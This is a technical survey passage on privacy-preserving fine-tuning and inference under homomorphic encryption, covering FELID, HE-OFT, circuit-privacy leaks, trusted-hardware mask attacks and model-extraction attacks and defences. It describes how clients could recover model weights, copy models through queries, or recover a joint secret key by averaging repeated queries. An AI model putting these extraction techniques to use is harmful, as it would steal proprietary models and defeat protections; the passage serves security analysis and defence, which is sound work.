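A client that never decrypts activations cannot use them to copy the model. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) achieves this by keeping all of the fine-tuning of a small language model encrypted, including backpropagation. In *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), clients instead start from a large model that is already public, and the encryption protects only what they add to it.

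### From encrypted classifiers to encrypted backpropagation

Earlier systems trained much less under encryption. *I can't see it but I can Fine-tune it* (Panzade, Takabi and Cai, 2024) describes BlindTuner, in which the client and the server both have a copy of the same vision transformer. The client runs it on its own images, encrypts the final outputs and uploads them. The server then trains a single classifying layer on these ciphertexts and sends it back for the client to decrypt. On DermaMNIST, a set of small skin images, training took 16 minutes and reached 76.1% accuracy, while an earlier system, Glyph (2020), took seven days to reach 73.2%. Much of BlindTuner's speed comes from running the transformer unencrypted on the client's machine, so it cannot keep the transformer secret from the client.

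In *PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA* (Li, Yu and Zhao, 2024), the model stays on the server. The server runs BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on encrypted text and returns encrypted predictions. The client decrypts them, computes the error and sends it to the server, which uses it to update its LoRA corrections. The error is the only input listed for this step in the paper's algorithm, but computing true gradients for LoRA would require the server to backpropagate under encryption.

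Rho and colleagues did this in 2025 for a two-layer version of BERT. FELID reuses most of their model design and focuses on speeding up the encrypted arithmetic.

### What FELID trains

The client converts its text into token vectors, encrypts them and uploads them. The server computes the predictions, the error, the gradients and the new weights, all as ciphertexts. The client can stay offline until it wants a prediction, which is the only thing it decrypts.

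The client needs the model's embedding table to convert the text, so FELID reveals part of the model. BERT's table has about 23 million weights, more than the 14 million in the two transformer layers that stay secret. In a large model, the table would be a much smaller share of the weights.

The server trains LoRA corrections to the query, key and value matrices in both transformer layers, along with the whole classifier on top. Each correction is a product of two matrices, AB, where A has two columns and B has two rows. The corrections have only about 18,000 weights, compared with about 590,000 in the classifier. But the gradients for the first layer's corrections still have to pass back through the second layer, which is the step BlindFed was designed to avoid.

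As in BlindFed, softmax has to go. FELID compares each query with each key by their distance and gives the pair the weight

exp(−‖query − key‖² / 16)

A key identical to the query gets a weight of 1, and one at a distance of 4 gets 0.37. The exponent is never positive, so the exponential stays between 0 and 1. The weights do not have to add up to 1, so the server needs no division. To adapt the original model to this change, Zhang and colleagues retrained it on unencrypted text for 30 to 60 minutes, partly by knowledge distillation.

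### Arranging a batch inside the ciphertexts

A CKKS ciphertext in FELID has 32,768 slots, each holding one number. Adding or multiplying two ciphertexts combines the numbers slot by slot. To combine numbers in different slots, the server first has to rotate the ciphertext, which moves every number by the same distance. Rotation is one of the most computationally intensive operations in encrypted matrix arithmetic, so the arrangement of the numbers greatly affects how much computation the server has to do.

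Suppose a batch has three texts of two tokens each, and each token is a vector of three numbers. Rho and colleagues put each text in its own ciphertext, one token after the other. A linear layer combines the three numbers of a token, but they are in different slots, so the server must rotate the ciphertext.

FELID instead puts the first number of all six tokens in ciphertext c₁, the second numbers in c₂ and the third numbers in c₃. If the layer computes twice the first number plus five times the second minus the third, the server calculates 2c₁ + 5c₂ − c₃. This gives the result for all six tokens without any rotations.

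A batch of 16 texts of 128 tokens has 2,048 numbers for each position in the vector. Each ciphertext holds 16 positions, so the whole batch takes 48 ciphertexts. Some rotations remain because several positions share a ciphertext. In each layer, computing the queries, keys and values takes 480 rotations and one level, compared with 102,480 rotations and three levels for the earlier method.

Other systems also pack several inputs together, but often in fixed numbers. *MOAI* packs 256 at a time, so a batch of 16 would leave more than 90% of its slots empty. Fine-tuning typically uses batches of 4 to 64, and FELID adjusts its packing to the batch size.

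FELID also saves time by applying a function such as GELU during bootstrapping, the step that refreshes ciphertexts. It uses a recent technique that lets CKKS do this, much as TFHE does with its lookup tables. In a test on one layer's activation step, this was 4.3 times as fast as computing the function separately.

### What the 650 seconds cover

Zhang and colleagues summarise their result as fine-tuning a two-layer model with a batch size of 16 in 650 seconds. Their detailed timings show that the 650 seconds cover one training step, which consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and one weight update for 16 texts, on a single H200 graphics processor.

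| Part of one training step | Method of Rho and colleagues | FELID |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations | 3,806 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Nonlinear functions computed separately | 338 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Bootstrapping in both passes | 1,063 seconds | 388 seconds |
| Weight update | 31 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total | 5,238 seconds | 651 seconds |

A complete fine-tuning run on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, would take nearly six days. One pass over its roughly 2,500 training examples takes 157 steps, or about 28 hours, and Zhang and colleagues use five passes.

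The eightfold speedup compares the two methods in the same software on the same processor. Rho and colleagues originally used a proprietary library, HEaaN, which multiplies and rotates ciphertexts five to six times as fast as FELID's library and bootstraps 3.5 to 8 times as fast, even on a cheaper graphics card. Their original program may therefore not be much slower than FELID in practice, though FELID would probably also run several times faster with a better library.

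The backward pass took 258 seconds, less than the forward pass at 372. Encrypted backpropagation is thus now feasible, at least for a small model. Running time grows in proportion to the number of layers, so a twelve-layer model would need about 65 minutes per step, or 1.9 seconds per token. BlindFed's server spends about 2.8 seconds per token vector on the forward pass alone. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but it gives little reason to think that hybrid training still saves the server much time.

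Encryption reduced accuracy only slightly. The average score on three language tasks was 0.750 with unencrypted LoRA training and 0.746 with encrypted training. The original softmax model, with all its weights trained, scored 0.754. But the model is weak to begin with. On RTE, which has only two possible answers, it was right about 60% of the time in each case, so these tests provide little evidence of how well a large model would tolerate the same treatment.

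### Who can read what the model has learned

Weights computed from encrypted data are also encrypted. After training, FELID's server holds the original model in readable form and the corrections as ciphertexts under the client's key. The server can use the corrections to answer that client's queries, but it cannot read the corrections, sell them to other customers or merge them into its model. The client has the key but not the ciphertexts, so neither party can use the adapted model without the other. If the client loses its key, the corrections become unusable.

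A company that wanted to own the adapted model, or a hospital that wanted to take its corrections elsewhere, would need a decryption step that FELID's protocol does not include.

If the client decrypts the corrections, it may learn about the secret model. Suppose the model multiplies its input x by two secret weights, w = 4 and then v = 3, and the server trains a correction c that it adds to w. The output is v(w + c)x. With c = 0 and x = 2, the output is 24. The client can then work out that vw = 12, but not v or w separately.

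Now suppose the correct answer was 23.5, so the output is 0.5 too high. With the usual squared error, the gradient for c is 0.5 × v × x = 3. A client that sees this gradient can divide it by 0.5 × 2 to get v = 3, and so w = 4. The output alone did not reveal these values, but the gradient does, because every gradient is calculated using the secret weights above it.

Real corrections are harder to interpret because they add up the gradients of many training examples, and because FELID's training method, AdamW, rescales each gradient according to its recent size. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a transformer a client could rebuild from these corrections. But the example shows that releasing them is not necessarily harmless, especially if the client receives them after every step.

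The server could mask the corrections before decryption, as BlindFed does with skipped blocks, and so obtain them without showing them to the client. The company would then own weights trained on patients' records, and those weights could reveal information about the patients. The hospital would have to agree to this, and encryption alone would no longer protect its data.

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) avoids the difficulty by giving the client the learned part from the start. It uses secret sharing instead of homomorphic encryption, and it trains a prompt, a set of extra vectors that the client puts in front of its text. The client tries different prompts, sees the model's final outputs and adjusts the prompt without gradients. The server never sees the prompt. The client computes the prompt from outputs it is allowed to see, so having it reveals nothing more about the model. Training the prompt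 was about 12 times as fast as fine-tuning all the weights under secret sharing, which took about ten minutes and 970 GB of traffic per step for the 24-layer model RoBERTa-large.

### What the returned ciphertext can reveal

Full encryption also leaves the ciphertext of the final answer, which can carry traces of the server's weights in its noise.

The toy scheme with messages at positions 0, 16, 32 and 48 is enough to show how. Suppose the client encrypts 0 with a noise of 2, and the server multiplies the ciphertext by a secret weight of 3. The result decrypts to 0, as it would for any other weight. But the client has the key, so it can look at the position before rounding. The position is 6, and since the client chose the noise itself, it divides 6 by 2 and learns that the weight is 3. (The mask would give the weight away too, but the server can disguise it by adding a fresh encryption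 of 0.)

In a layer with many inputs, the noise in the result is a weighted sum of the noise terms the client chose, so each query gives the client an equation for the weights, even if every message is 0.

A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the server's computation, or circuit, beyond the decrypted result. Ordinary homomorphic encryption does not guarantee this. *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Kluczniak and Santato, 2025) warns that returned ciphertexts "may completely leak the circuit". FELID's threat model covers only a server that tries to read the client's data, not a client that studies the server's replies.

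The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds a large random number to the noise before it returns the ciphertext. If the server picks a number between one and a million and the trace is 6, then in all but a few cases in a million, the client sees a total that a different trace could have produced just as easily.

For CKKS, Kluczniak and Santato prove that the added noise must grow exponentially with the desired security level. At the common level of 128 bits, the noise must be at least about 64 bits larger than the errors it hides, a factor of roughly 10¹⁹. They also show that this bound is essentially tight, because with appreciably less noise an attacker can tell two computations apart more often than the security level allows. For a variant in which 2 to 32 parties decrypt jointly, with up to 1,024 queries, they calculate a figure of 81 to 90 bits.

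Flooding is computationally demanding because CKKS treats noise as part of the answer. To keep the answer readable after flooding, the server has to compute it to about 19 more decimal digits than the client needs. FELID's combined step of bootstrapping and applying a function is accurate to about one part in 10,000. Noise 10¹⁹ times as large as that error would make the answer unreadable, so FELID could not add flooding without changing its settings.

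Flooding is easier with exact schemes because they can round small noise away, but it still slows them down. *XONN* (2019) estimates that flooding would make the encrypted part of Gazelle, one of the masked inference systems described earlier, take 3 to 3.6 times as long. *Gazelle* proposes two methods for circuit privacy, but its software includes neither.

*Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) likewise leaves out flooding because of its overhead, and notes that the widely used libraries SEAL and Lattigo do not provide circuit privacy. It argues that practical attacks are limited because a long computation scrambles the traces and the noise can hold much less information than the server's data contains. This argument is reasonable for a few answers from a deep network, but weaker when a client can send thousands of queries, each returning new noise.

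Flooding is also proven secure only for semi-honest clients that generate their keys properly and send fresh ciphertexts. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* reports that no mechanism is known for malicious clients. A company that uses full encryption can therefore say that its clients see no activations, but it needs further measures to say that they see only the answers.

### HE-OFT: a public model with a secret last layer

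HE-OFT is for several organisations that want to train a classifier together without showing each other their data or letting anyone, themselves included, read the result. They all have the same public model, called the backbone. Kanpak and colleagues used RoBERTa-base for text and ViT-B/16 for images.

The clients encrypt with a version of CKKS in which each client holds a share of the secret key. Anyone can encrypt, and the server can compute on the ciphertexts, but a set number of clients must cooperate to decrypt them. The protocol has three stages.

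In the first, each client trains a LoRA adapter inside the backbone, along with a classifier head, on its own data without encryption. The head is a linear layer that turns the backbone's 768 outputs into one score per class. The client keeps the adapter. For the head, it subtracts the public starting values from the trained values, encrypts the difference and uploads it once.

In the second stage, the server averages the encrypted heads. A client with many examples of a class counts for more in that class. If one hospital has 30 melanoma images and moved a weight by 0.8, and another has 10 and moved it by 0.4, the shared head moves it by

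(30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4) / 40 = 0.7

The server does the division under encryption too. If it published the total of 40, all the hospitals but one could together subtract their counts from it and learn how many melanoma images the last one has.

The shared head can work with the bare backbone or with each client's own adapter, and the better choice depends on the task. On AG-News, which has news articles in four classes, the bare backbone gives 65% accuracy and the adapters 48%. On Banking77, which has 77 kinds of customer request, the bare backbone gives 21% and the adapters 69%. The clients test both options under encryption and decrypt only the identity of the better one.

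In the third stage, a client with a new text or image runs the backbone itself, encrypts the 768 numbers it outputs and sends them to the server. The server multiplies them by the encrypted head and finds the highest score through encrypted comparisons. The clients then jointly convert the encrypted label so that only the client that sent the query can read it. The protocol doesn't return the scores, because a client could use those from a few hundred queries to solve for a linear head. It also limits the number of queries each client may send.

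The shared part has to be linear and come last because the client runs everything before it on unencrypted data. If the shared weights were in the sixth of twelve blocks, all later activations would depend on encrypted weights, and the remaining attention and GELU steps would have to run under encryption. With the shared part at the end, the server needs to compute only one encrypted matrix product and the comparisons, however large the backbone is.

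### What the secrecy costs in accuracy and time

HE-OFT reached between 61% and 79% accuracy in experiments with ten clients that had very uneven mixtures of classes. The table compares it with a disclosed model, for which the clients also average their adapters but everyone can read the result.

| Task | Classes | One client alone | Disclosed model | All data pooled | HE-OFT's share of the disclosed model's accuracy |
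|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 47.5% | 73.9% | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| TREC | 6 | 40.0% | 71.1% | 96.7% | 85.4% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 45.1% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 85.3% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 24.9% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 19.7% | 78.4% | 89.3% | 96.3% |

The 85% to 96% figure is therefore relative to a model that is already much less accurate because it was trained in a single round on divided data. On TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types, HE-OFT is 61% accurate, compared with 97% for training on the pooled data. On every task except DBpedia, dividing the data reduces accuracy more than keeping the head secret does. Each client still does far better than it would by training alone.

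A query takes 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core, depending on the number of classes. Kanpak and colleagues project one to four minutes if a graphics processor does the bootstrapping.

Answering a query also requires the other clients. The scheme permits any decryption threshold from two clients up to all of them, but the tested version needs every client for every answer. Nobody gets a label if one hospital's connection fails, or can ever use the head again if a hospital destroys its key share. A lower threshold would solve this but would also let a smaller group collude to decrypt the head.

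The server must also be honest. A dishonest server could submit part of the encrypted head for decryption and present it as the answer to a query. The clients could not tell the difference, because an encrypted answer and an encrypted piece of the head both look like random ciphertexts.

HE-OFT also shows how hard it is to meet the standard rule for flooding. Under that rule, the noise that clients add when they jointly convert a label should be about 2⁶⁴ times as large as the noise already in the ciphertext, which is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁷. But the scale of the encrypted numbers is only 2⁴⁵, so noise of that size would erase the label. The tested version adds far less, so a client working with the server could repeat the same query about 500,000 times, average out the noise and recover the joint secret key. Kanpak and colleagues recommend blocking repeated queries and raising the added noise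 to 2²⁵. That would keep the label readable and make averaging impractical, but it would not satisfy the rule.

HE-OFT does not protect a secret base model, because every client has the backbone's weights and runs them on its own machine. The protected head has 3,072 weights for four classes and 76,800 for a hundred, while the backbone, which anyone can download, has roughly a hundred million. A company could put such a head on a private model, but its server would then have to run that model on encrypted inputs, which would bring back the overhead of full encryption.

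### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is a faster alternative to both designs and slows a model down by only a few percent. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, consider it more practical than homomorphic encryption for language models, but note that the sealed part of a processor often lacks the memory and speed to run a whole large model. Newer chips are beginning to extend the protection to graphics processors, but many systems still seal only part of the computation. These systems give an ordinary graphics processor the weights in a secret order and the activations hidden by random masks. Computing the effect of a new mask takes too long inside the sealed area, so they prepare a small set of masks in advance and mix them in different proportions. Every mixture lies in the small space spanned by the original masks,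 so an attacker who observes enough mixtures can work out that space and then the secret order of the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes and showed that the attack also works on models with 405 billion parameters. A system that seals the whole model or draws fresh masks each time would avoid the attack, which does not break the chip itself.

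## Copying a model from its answers when the queries are encrypted

Even under full encryption, the client receives the model's answers and can train a copy on enough of them. *RobPI* (2026) lists better resistance to layer-by-layer extraction as one of two main advantages of fully encrypted inference, but that resistance doesn't extend to the final output. Biswas and colleagues compare Safhire with four other approaches to private inference and note that extraction from final outputs applies to all of them, and that all of them treat it as out of scope.

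No scheme could completely stop an attacker from copying a model using its answers, so a model owner can only make copying slower, more expensive or less accurate. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models openly while their owners keep control over their use, proves that perfect security is impossible against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited answers from the model.

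### Exact weights and working copies

Recovering exact weights from outputs alone takes many queries. The 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed roughly 30 per parameter for its largest network. At that rate, extracting BlindFed's ViT-Base would take about 2.6 billion queries, though nobody has shown that the attack works at that size. BlindFed takes 27 minutes per encrypted image, so a single machine would need more than 100,000 years to answer that many queries.

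Parts of a large model can be much easier to recover. Kanpak and colleagues mention an attack that obtained the final layer of a commercial language model for a few tens of dollars. The attack combined two features of the service, which returned the logarithms of its word probabilities and let customers make chosen words more or less likely. The providers then restricted that combination.

A more realistic goal for most thieves is a working copy, made by training a student network on the model's answers (knowledge distillation). The student doesn't need the original's architecture or size, and it only has to work on the inputs the thief cares about. Zhao reports that researchers have reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources, and that later work made such copying affordable through better-chosen prompts. A language model provides much more training data per query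 than a classifier, because every word of a long answer is a training example, while a classifier returns one label.

The number of answers a hospital needs to copy the secret model may depend little on that model's size. The hospital could download a public vision model, send its own slides to the company's service, and fine-tune the public model on the labels it gets back. The public model already recognises shapes and textures, so it only has to learn the diagnosis from the answers.

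### Copying an encrypted digit classifier

Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this kind of copying on a fully encrypted service in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*. The service runs a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, built with Zama's Concrete-ML software. It returns only the network's top prediction.

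The attacker starts with 1,000 labelled digits, which a provider might hand out so that customers can test the service. It brightens the pixels of each digit by a small amount, encrypts the altered image and asks for a label. It then repeats this with larger changes. After four rounds, or 4,000 queries, the attacker trains its own network on the original and altered images together. (The abstract's figure of 5,000 queries includes the 1,000 images the attacker already had.)

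The copy was 88% accurate, compared with 96% for the original, which was trained on 50,000 images. Brightening every pixel, including the background, produced a copy that was 85% accurate after 3,000 queries. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tried a common countermeasure, in which the owner adds altered images to the original's training data. It didn't help, and the best copies of the models trained this way were 89% and 90% accurate.

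These results are weaker evidence of model extraction than they appear. Simple classifiers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits often reach accuracies in the high eighties without any help, and the experiment has no run in which the attacker trains on its own 1,000 images alone, so the stolen answers may have contributed very little. The copy and the original were also tested on different sets of images.

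The experiment does show that full encryption does not hinder the attacker. The operator of an unencrypted service might notice 4,000 queries made from 1,000 pictures, because each picture arrives four times with slight changes, but here the server received only ciphertexts that looked unrelated.

### The monitor that cannot read its own alarm

Providers usually watch for copying by inspecting queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and found that the most prominent defences were altering the outputs and monitoring. Monitoring alerts the owner that someone may be stealing the model, but the owner must then act to protect it, for example by closing the account.

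One type of monitor stores a client's recent queries and measures how far each new query is from them. Real photographs are usually far apart, while an attacker who changes one picture a little at a time produces queries that are close together. When the queries are encrypted, the server can compute the distances but not read them, just as BlindFed's server cannot spot duplicate images. Only the client, who may be the attacker, can decrypt the result.

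Chaturvedi and colleagues go through other detectors and find the same problem. Some look for unusual patterns in a network's hidden layers, some remove noise from an image and check how much it changed, and some compare the answers of two differently trained models. Kanpak and colleagues add three defences that also depend on reading the query:

- giving misleading answers to inputs that look unusual
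- making suspicious clients solve a computing puzzle before they get an answer
- planting a few deliberately wrong answers, so that the owner can later recognise a copy that repeats them

Both groups conclude that such defences fail under encryption. That is true of any defence that requires the owner to know whether a query is suspicious, but a server can also use the result of an encrypted check without reading it. It could compute an encrypted flag that is 1 for an ordinary query and 0 for a suspicious one, then multiply the encrypted answer by the flag, so that a suspicious query returns zero. HE-OFT already makes encrypted comparisons of this kind for other purposes.

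Neither group tests such a filter, and it would have serious drawbacks. It would add comparisons, which are the slowest part of an HE-OFT query. A thief could learn from the zeros which queries trigger the filter, but the owner would not know that anyone had triggered it. Honest clients with unusual images would lose their answers, and the owner would not notice the mistake. Ordinary homomorphic encryption also cannot compare queries encrypted under different keys, so a thief could spread similar images over several accounts.

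Encryption leaves some information visible. The server still knows which account sent a query, when it arrived and how many came before it.

### A limit on monitoring even readable queries

Karchmer (2023) proves in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* that a server's ability to detect extraction by inspecting queries is limited, even when it can read them. The result covers defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches dishonest clients before they can reverse engineer the model. Karchmer shows that, for any model that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, no efficient defence of this kind that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

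The proof relies on the assumption that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. Suppose someone has a secret string of bits, such as 1, 0, 1, and reveals whether certain groups of them add up to an even or an odd number. Here the first and third bits have an even sum, and the first and second have an odd one. A few such facts are enough to work out the secret. But if a fixed share of the facts are wrong, the problem is believed to be infeasible for long strings. Karchmer assumes a strong version of this, in which even an attacker with far more computing time than usual cannot solve the problem. Homomorphic encryption protects ciphertexts with closely related noisy equations.

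The attack uses such noise to disguise its queries. They look like an honest client's queries to an efficient monitor, but the attacker knows their hidden structure and can use it to interpret the answers. The attacker can choose all its queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the monitor works.

The theorem does not directly cover the models in this field. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, and nobody knows whether a moderately sized tree could approximate a large vision model. Karchmer also extends the underlying method to a wider class of input distributions with independent features, but only for functions that depend on very few features. Neighbouring pixels in a skin image are far from independent. A monitor might still work well on real images, but that would have to be shown separately, because there can be no general proof that monitoring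 is enough.

Under the same framework, monitoring that forced clients to send ordinary-looking queries would protect a model if nobody could learn it from ordinary random examples. Most commercial classifiers probably don't meet this condition, because student networks do learn from ordinary examples in distillation.

Encrypting queries removes a useful way to detect model extraction, but readable queries would not guarantee safety either. Oliynyk and colleagues note that attackers can fool many existing defences and that others work only under specific conditions. *Model Privacy* (2025) finds that proposed defences often lack a theoretical foundation and a standard way to evaluate them.

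### Returning a label instead of scores

A server can control how much information each answer contains without reading the query. Suppose a model has one input, x, and two classes, and the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by 3x − 6. A client that sees the scores can solve for the 3 and the −6 with two queries, as it could for the coefficients of any linear layer with one input.

A client that sees only the label has to repeatedly halve an interval, as in SEEK, to find where the label changes. If it starts with "dog" at 0 and "cat" at 4, ten more labels locate the boundary at x = 2 to within 0.004. The client can't tell 3x − 6 from 6x − 12, but this doesn't make the copy worse because both give the same label for every x.

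Kanpak and colleagues measured the difference between returning scores and returning labels on HE-OFT, in which several organisations share an encrypted linear head on top of a public model. They assume a dishonest client that sends random vectors instead of real features and fits a linear copy to the answers. With scores, the client can reproduce the head exactly after 769 queries. The table shows how many labels the client needs to make a copy that agrees with the head on about 90% of new inputs.

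| Task | Classes | Weights in the head | Queries with scores, exact copy | Queries with labels, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 3,072 | 769 | 12,000 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 10,752 | 769 | 50,000 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 59,136 | 769 | 200,000 |

Labels therefore make copying 16 to 260 times as expensive, and the copy is imperfect. The benefit is smallest for AG-News, which has the fewest classes. On that task, a copy that always gave the most common label would agree with the original model 49% of the time.

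HE-OFT's server needs a lot of computation to return only the label instead of the scores, because it has to compare the encrypted scores to find the highest. With four classes, a query takes 2.6 seconds on one processor core when the server returns the scores and 443 seconds when it returns only the label.

The comparisons also rely on the client to keep its features within bounds. CKKS has no exact comparison, so the server uses polynomials, such as (3x − x³)/2, that push a positive difference towards 1 and a negative one towards −1. Applied three times, this polynomial turns 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. But it turns 3, which is outside its range, into −9 and then 351. A client can cause this deliberately by encrypting very large features. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that the server then returns a polynomial of the scores instead of a label, which might reveal much more about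 the head. Proofs that the features stay within bounds would prevent this, but HE-OFT does not include them.

### Noise on the answers

The server can also return some wrong labels on purpose. Kanpak and colleagues tested randomised response, the method from the earlier survey example. With four classes and ε = 1, the standard version returns the model's true label 48% of the time and each of the other three 17.5% of the time.

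On AG-News, the noise reduced the service's accuracy to 37%. The thief's copy, trained on 100,000 noisy labels, still agreed with the noiseless head on 77% of inputs. The copy learns the most common label in each region, which in a large set of answers is still the true one. The thief probably got better predictions than the honest clients did. At ε = 8, the noise had little effect on either the copy or the service. On Banking77, the noise harmed the copy more than the service below ε = 4, but at that level the service was right only 3% of the time.

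*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves a general version of this result for two-class models. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, the attacker needs only a logarithmic factor more queries. Kanpak and colleagues give the full factor as 8/(1 − 2ρ)² times a logarithm, where ρ is the share of wrong answers. The term before the logarithm is 32 when 25% of the answers are wrong and 200 when 40% are.

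These guarantees are for the worst case, and simple repetition often does better. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, a client that asks the same yes-or-no question nine times and takes the majority answer is right 95% of the time, provided the errors are independent. A service that can read the queries could prevent this by giving the same wrong answer whenever a question is repeated. A server that cannot recognise a repeated question would have to derive the noise from the query under encryption, which would add a great deal of computation. Even then, the client could change one pixel slightly to get an answer with new noise.

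Kanpak and colleagues mention, but did not test, another option that works on encrypted queries: drawing a slightly different head at random for each query. This would change only answers near a boundary, so it would affect honest clients less. Attackers can already get around it by using more queries.

### Counting queries

Noise affects every query equally, although a thief may send 100,000 and an honest client only a few hundred. Kanpak and colleagues therefore prefer a limit on the number of queries, which a server can enforce without reading them. For their linear heads, the number of labels needed for a copy is roughly

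Q ≈ 0.4 × C × d / ε

where C is the number of classes, d is the number of features (768 here), and ε now stands for the share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the original. For AG-News and 10% disagreement, this gives 0.4 × 4 × 768 / 0.1, or about 12,300.

Clients can pool their answers, so the limit for each must be lower. In a group of ten, the security proof allows for nine dishonest clients. To keep their joint copy below 90% agreement, each client may ask only about 1,300 questions on AG-News, or 22,000 on Banking77. An organisation that classifies 50 texts a day would reach the AG-News limit in less than a month. Keeping agreement below 80% would lower that limit to about 500.

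Even these limits may be too generous, because the attacker in the experiment only fits a linear model to random questions. A variant that spends half its queries searching for decision boundaries did worse in 13 of 15 tests, but on AG-News, with about 200,000 queries, it cut the copy's disagreement with the head from 0.72% to 0.41%. Kanpak and colleagues note that more sophisticated attacks solve for each boundary directly, with effort that grows only with the logarithm of the precision. An owner who fears a nearly perfect copy should therefore not rely on the formula.

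*OML* derives a more general cap from learning theory:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the owner wants to force on the copy, δ is the probability that the protection fails, and c is a constant. Any system that aims for this level of protection has to stay below the cap on queries, but staying below it does not guarantee safety. Halving ε quadruples the cap, whereas the copies of HE-OFT's heads needed only about twice as many queries to halve their error. Both c and d are hard to determine for a large network, so a company could not simply calculate its limit from the formula.

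A query limit only works if one attacker cannot pose as many customers. Preventing this is manageable for a company that signs contracts with a few hospitals, but hard for a public website. The server also has to count queries honestly. In HE-OFT, the clients own the model jointly and might not trust the server to do this, but a company that runs its own model has every reason to count honestly.

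Charging for queries is a weaker control. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a thief can recover the cost of the queries by no longer paying for the service or by selling access to the copy. Charging deters copying only when the queries cost more than the copy is worth.

Encrypted computing is currently slow enough to limit copying as well. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked Amazon's prediction service in 2016, each query took about a tenth of a second. At 443 seconds per encrypted query, the 12,000 queries for an AG-News copy would take two months on one processor core. Kanpak and colleagues project 56 seconds per query on a graphics processor, which would reduce the total to eight days. The encrypted Llama-3-8B described earlier needs 366 seconds for a prompt of 128 tokens, so 100,000 prompts would occupy its graphics processor for more than a year. Faster encryption would make these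 services practical for honest clients, but it would also remove this obstacle to copying.

Copying a model does not necessarily expose the records the original was trained on. Kanpak and colleagues trained a copy on 200,000 labels and used it to guess which examples had been in the original model's training data, but did no better than chance. This is reassuring for the organisations that supplied the data, but the researchers tested only a simple linear head, which has little capacity to memorise individual records.

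### Accepting only genuine inputs

The HE-OFT thief could send random vectors because nobody checked them. A system that accepted only genuine data would block these, along with the duplicate pictures and oversized features. Verified execution and authenticated data pipelines could help build such a system. Allen and colleagues suggest both, arguing that AI systems need protection at the level of the whole system as well as in the model.

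One building block is an oracle, the part of a trusted computer that fetches data from outside and guarantees where it came from. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report from a particular website. In a hospital, a sealed processor could fetch slides directly from the image archive, encrypt them and attach a certificate of their origin. The company would accept only queries with a valid certificate, so it would know that each slide came from the archive without being able to see it. The processor could also block a slide from being sent twice.

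In this respect, a private service could control its inputs more tightly than an ordinary website that accepts any picture. However, that control would come from the certificates, and the company would have to trust the maker of the sealed processor. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace part of that trust but would require more computation.

An oracle guarantees only the source of the data, so the processor will also certify artificial images that someone at the hospital puts into the archive. Genuine slides are also useful for copying. Kanpak and colleagues observe that a client whose honest inputs vary widely comes close to their attack, while one whose inputs repeat learns little from each new label. The check would therefore hinder a competitor that wants a general copy, but not a hospital that only needs a copy that works on its own slides.
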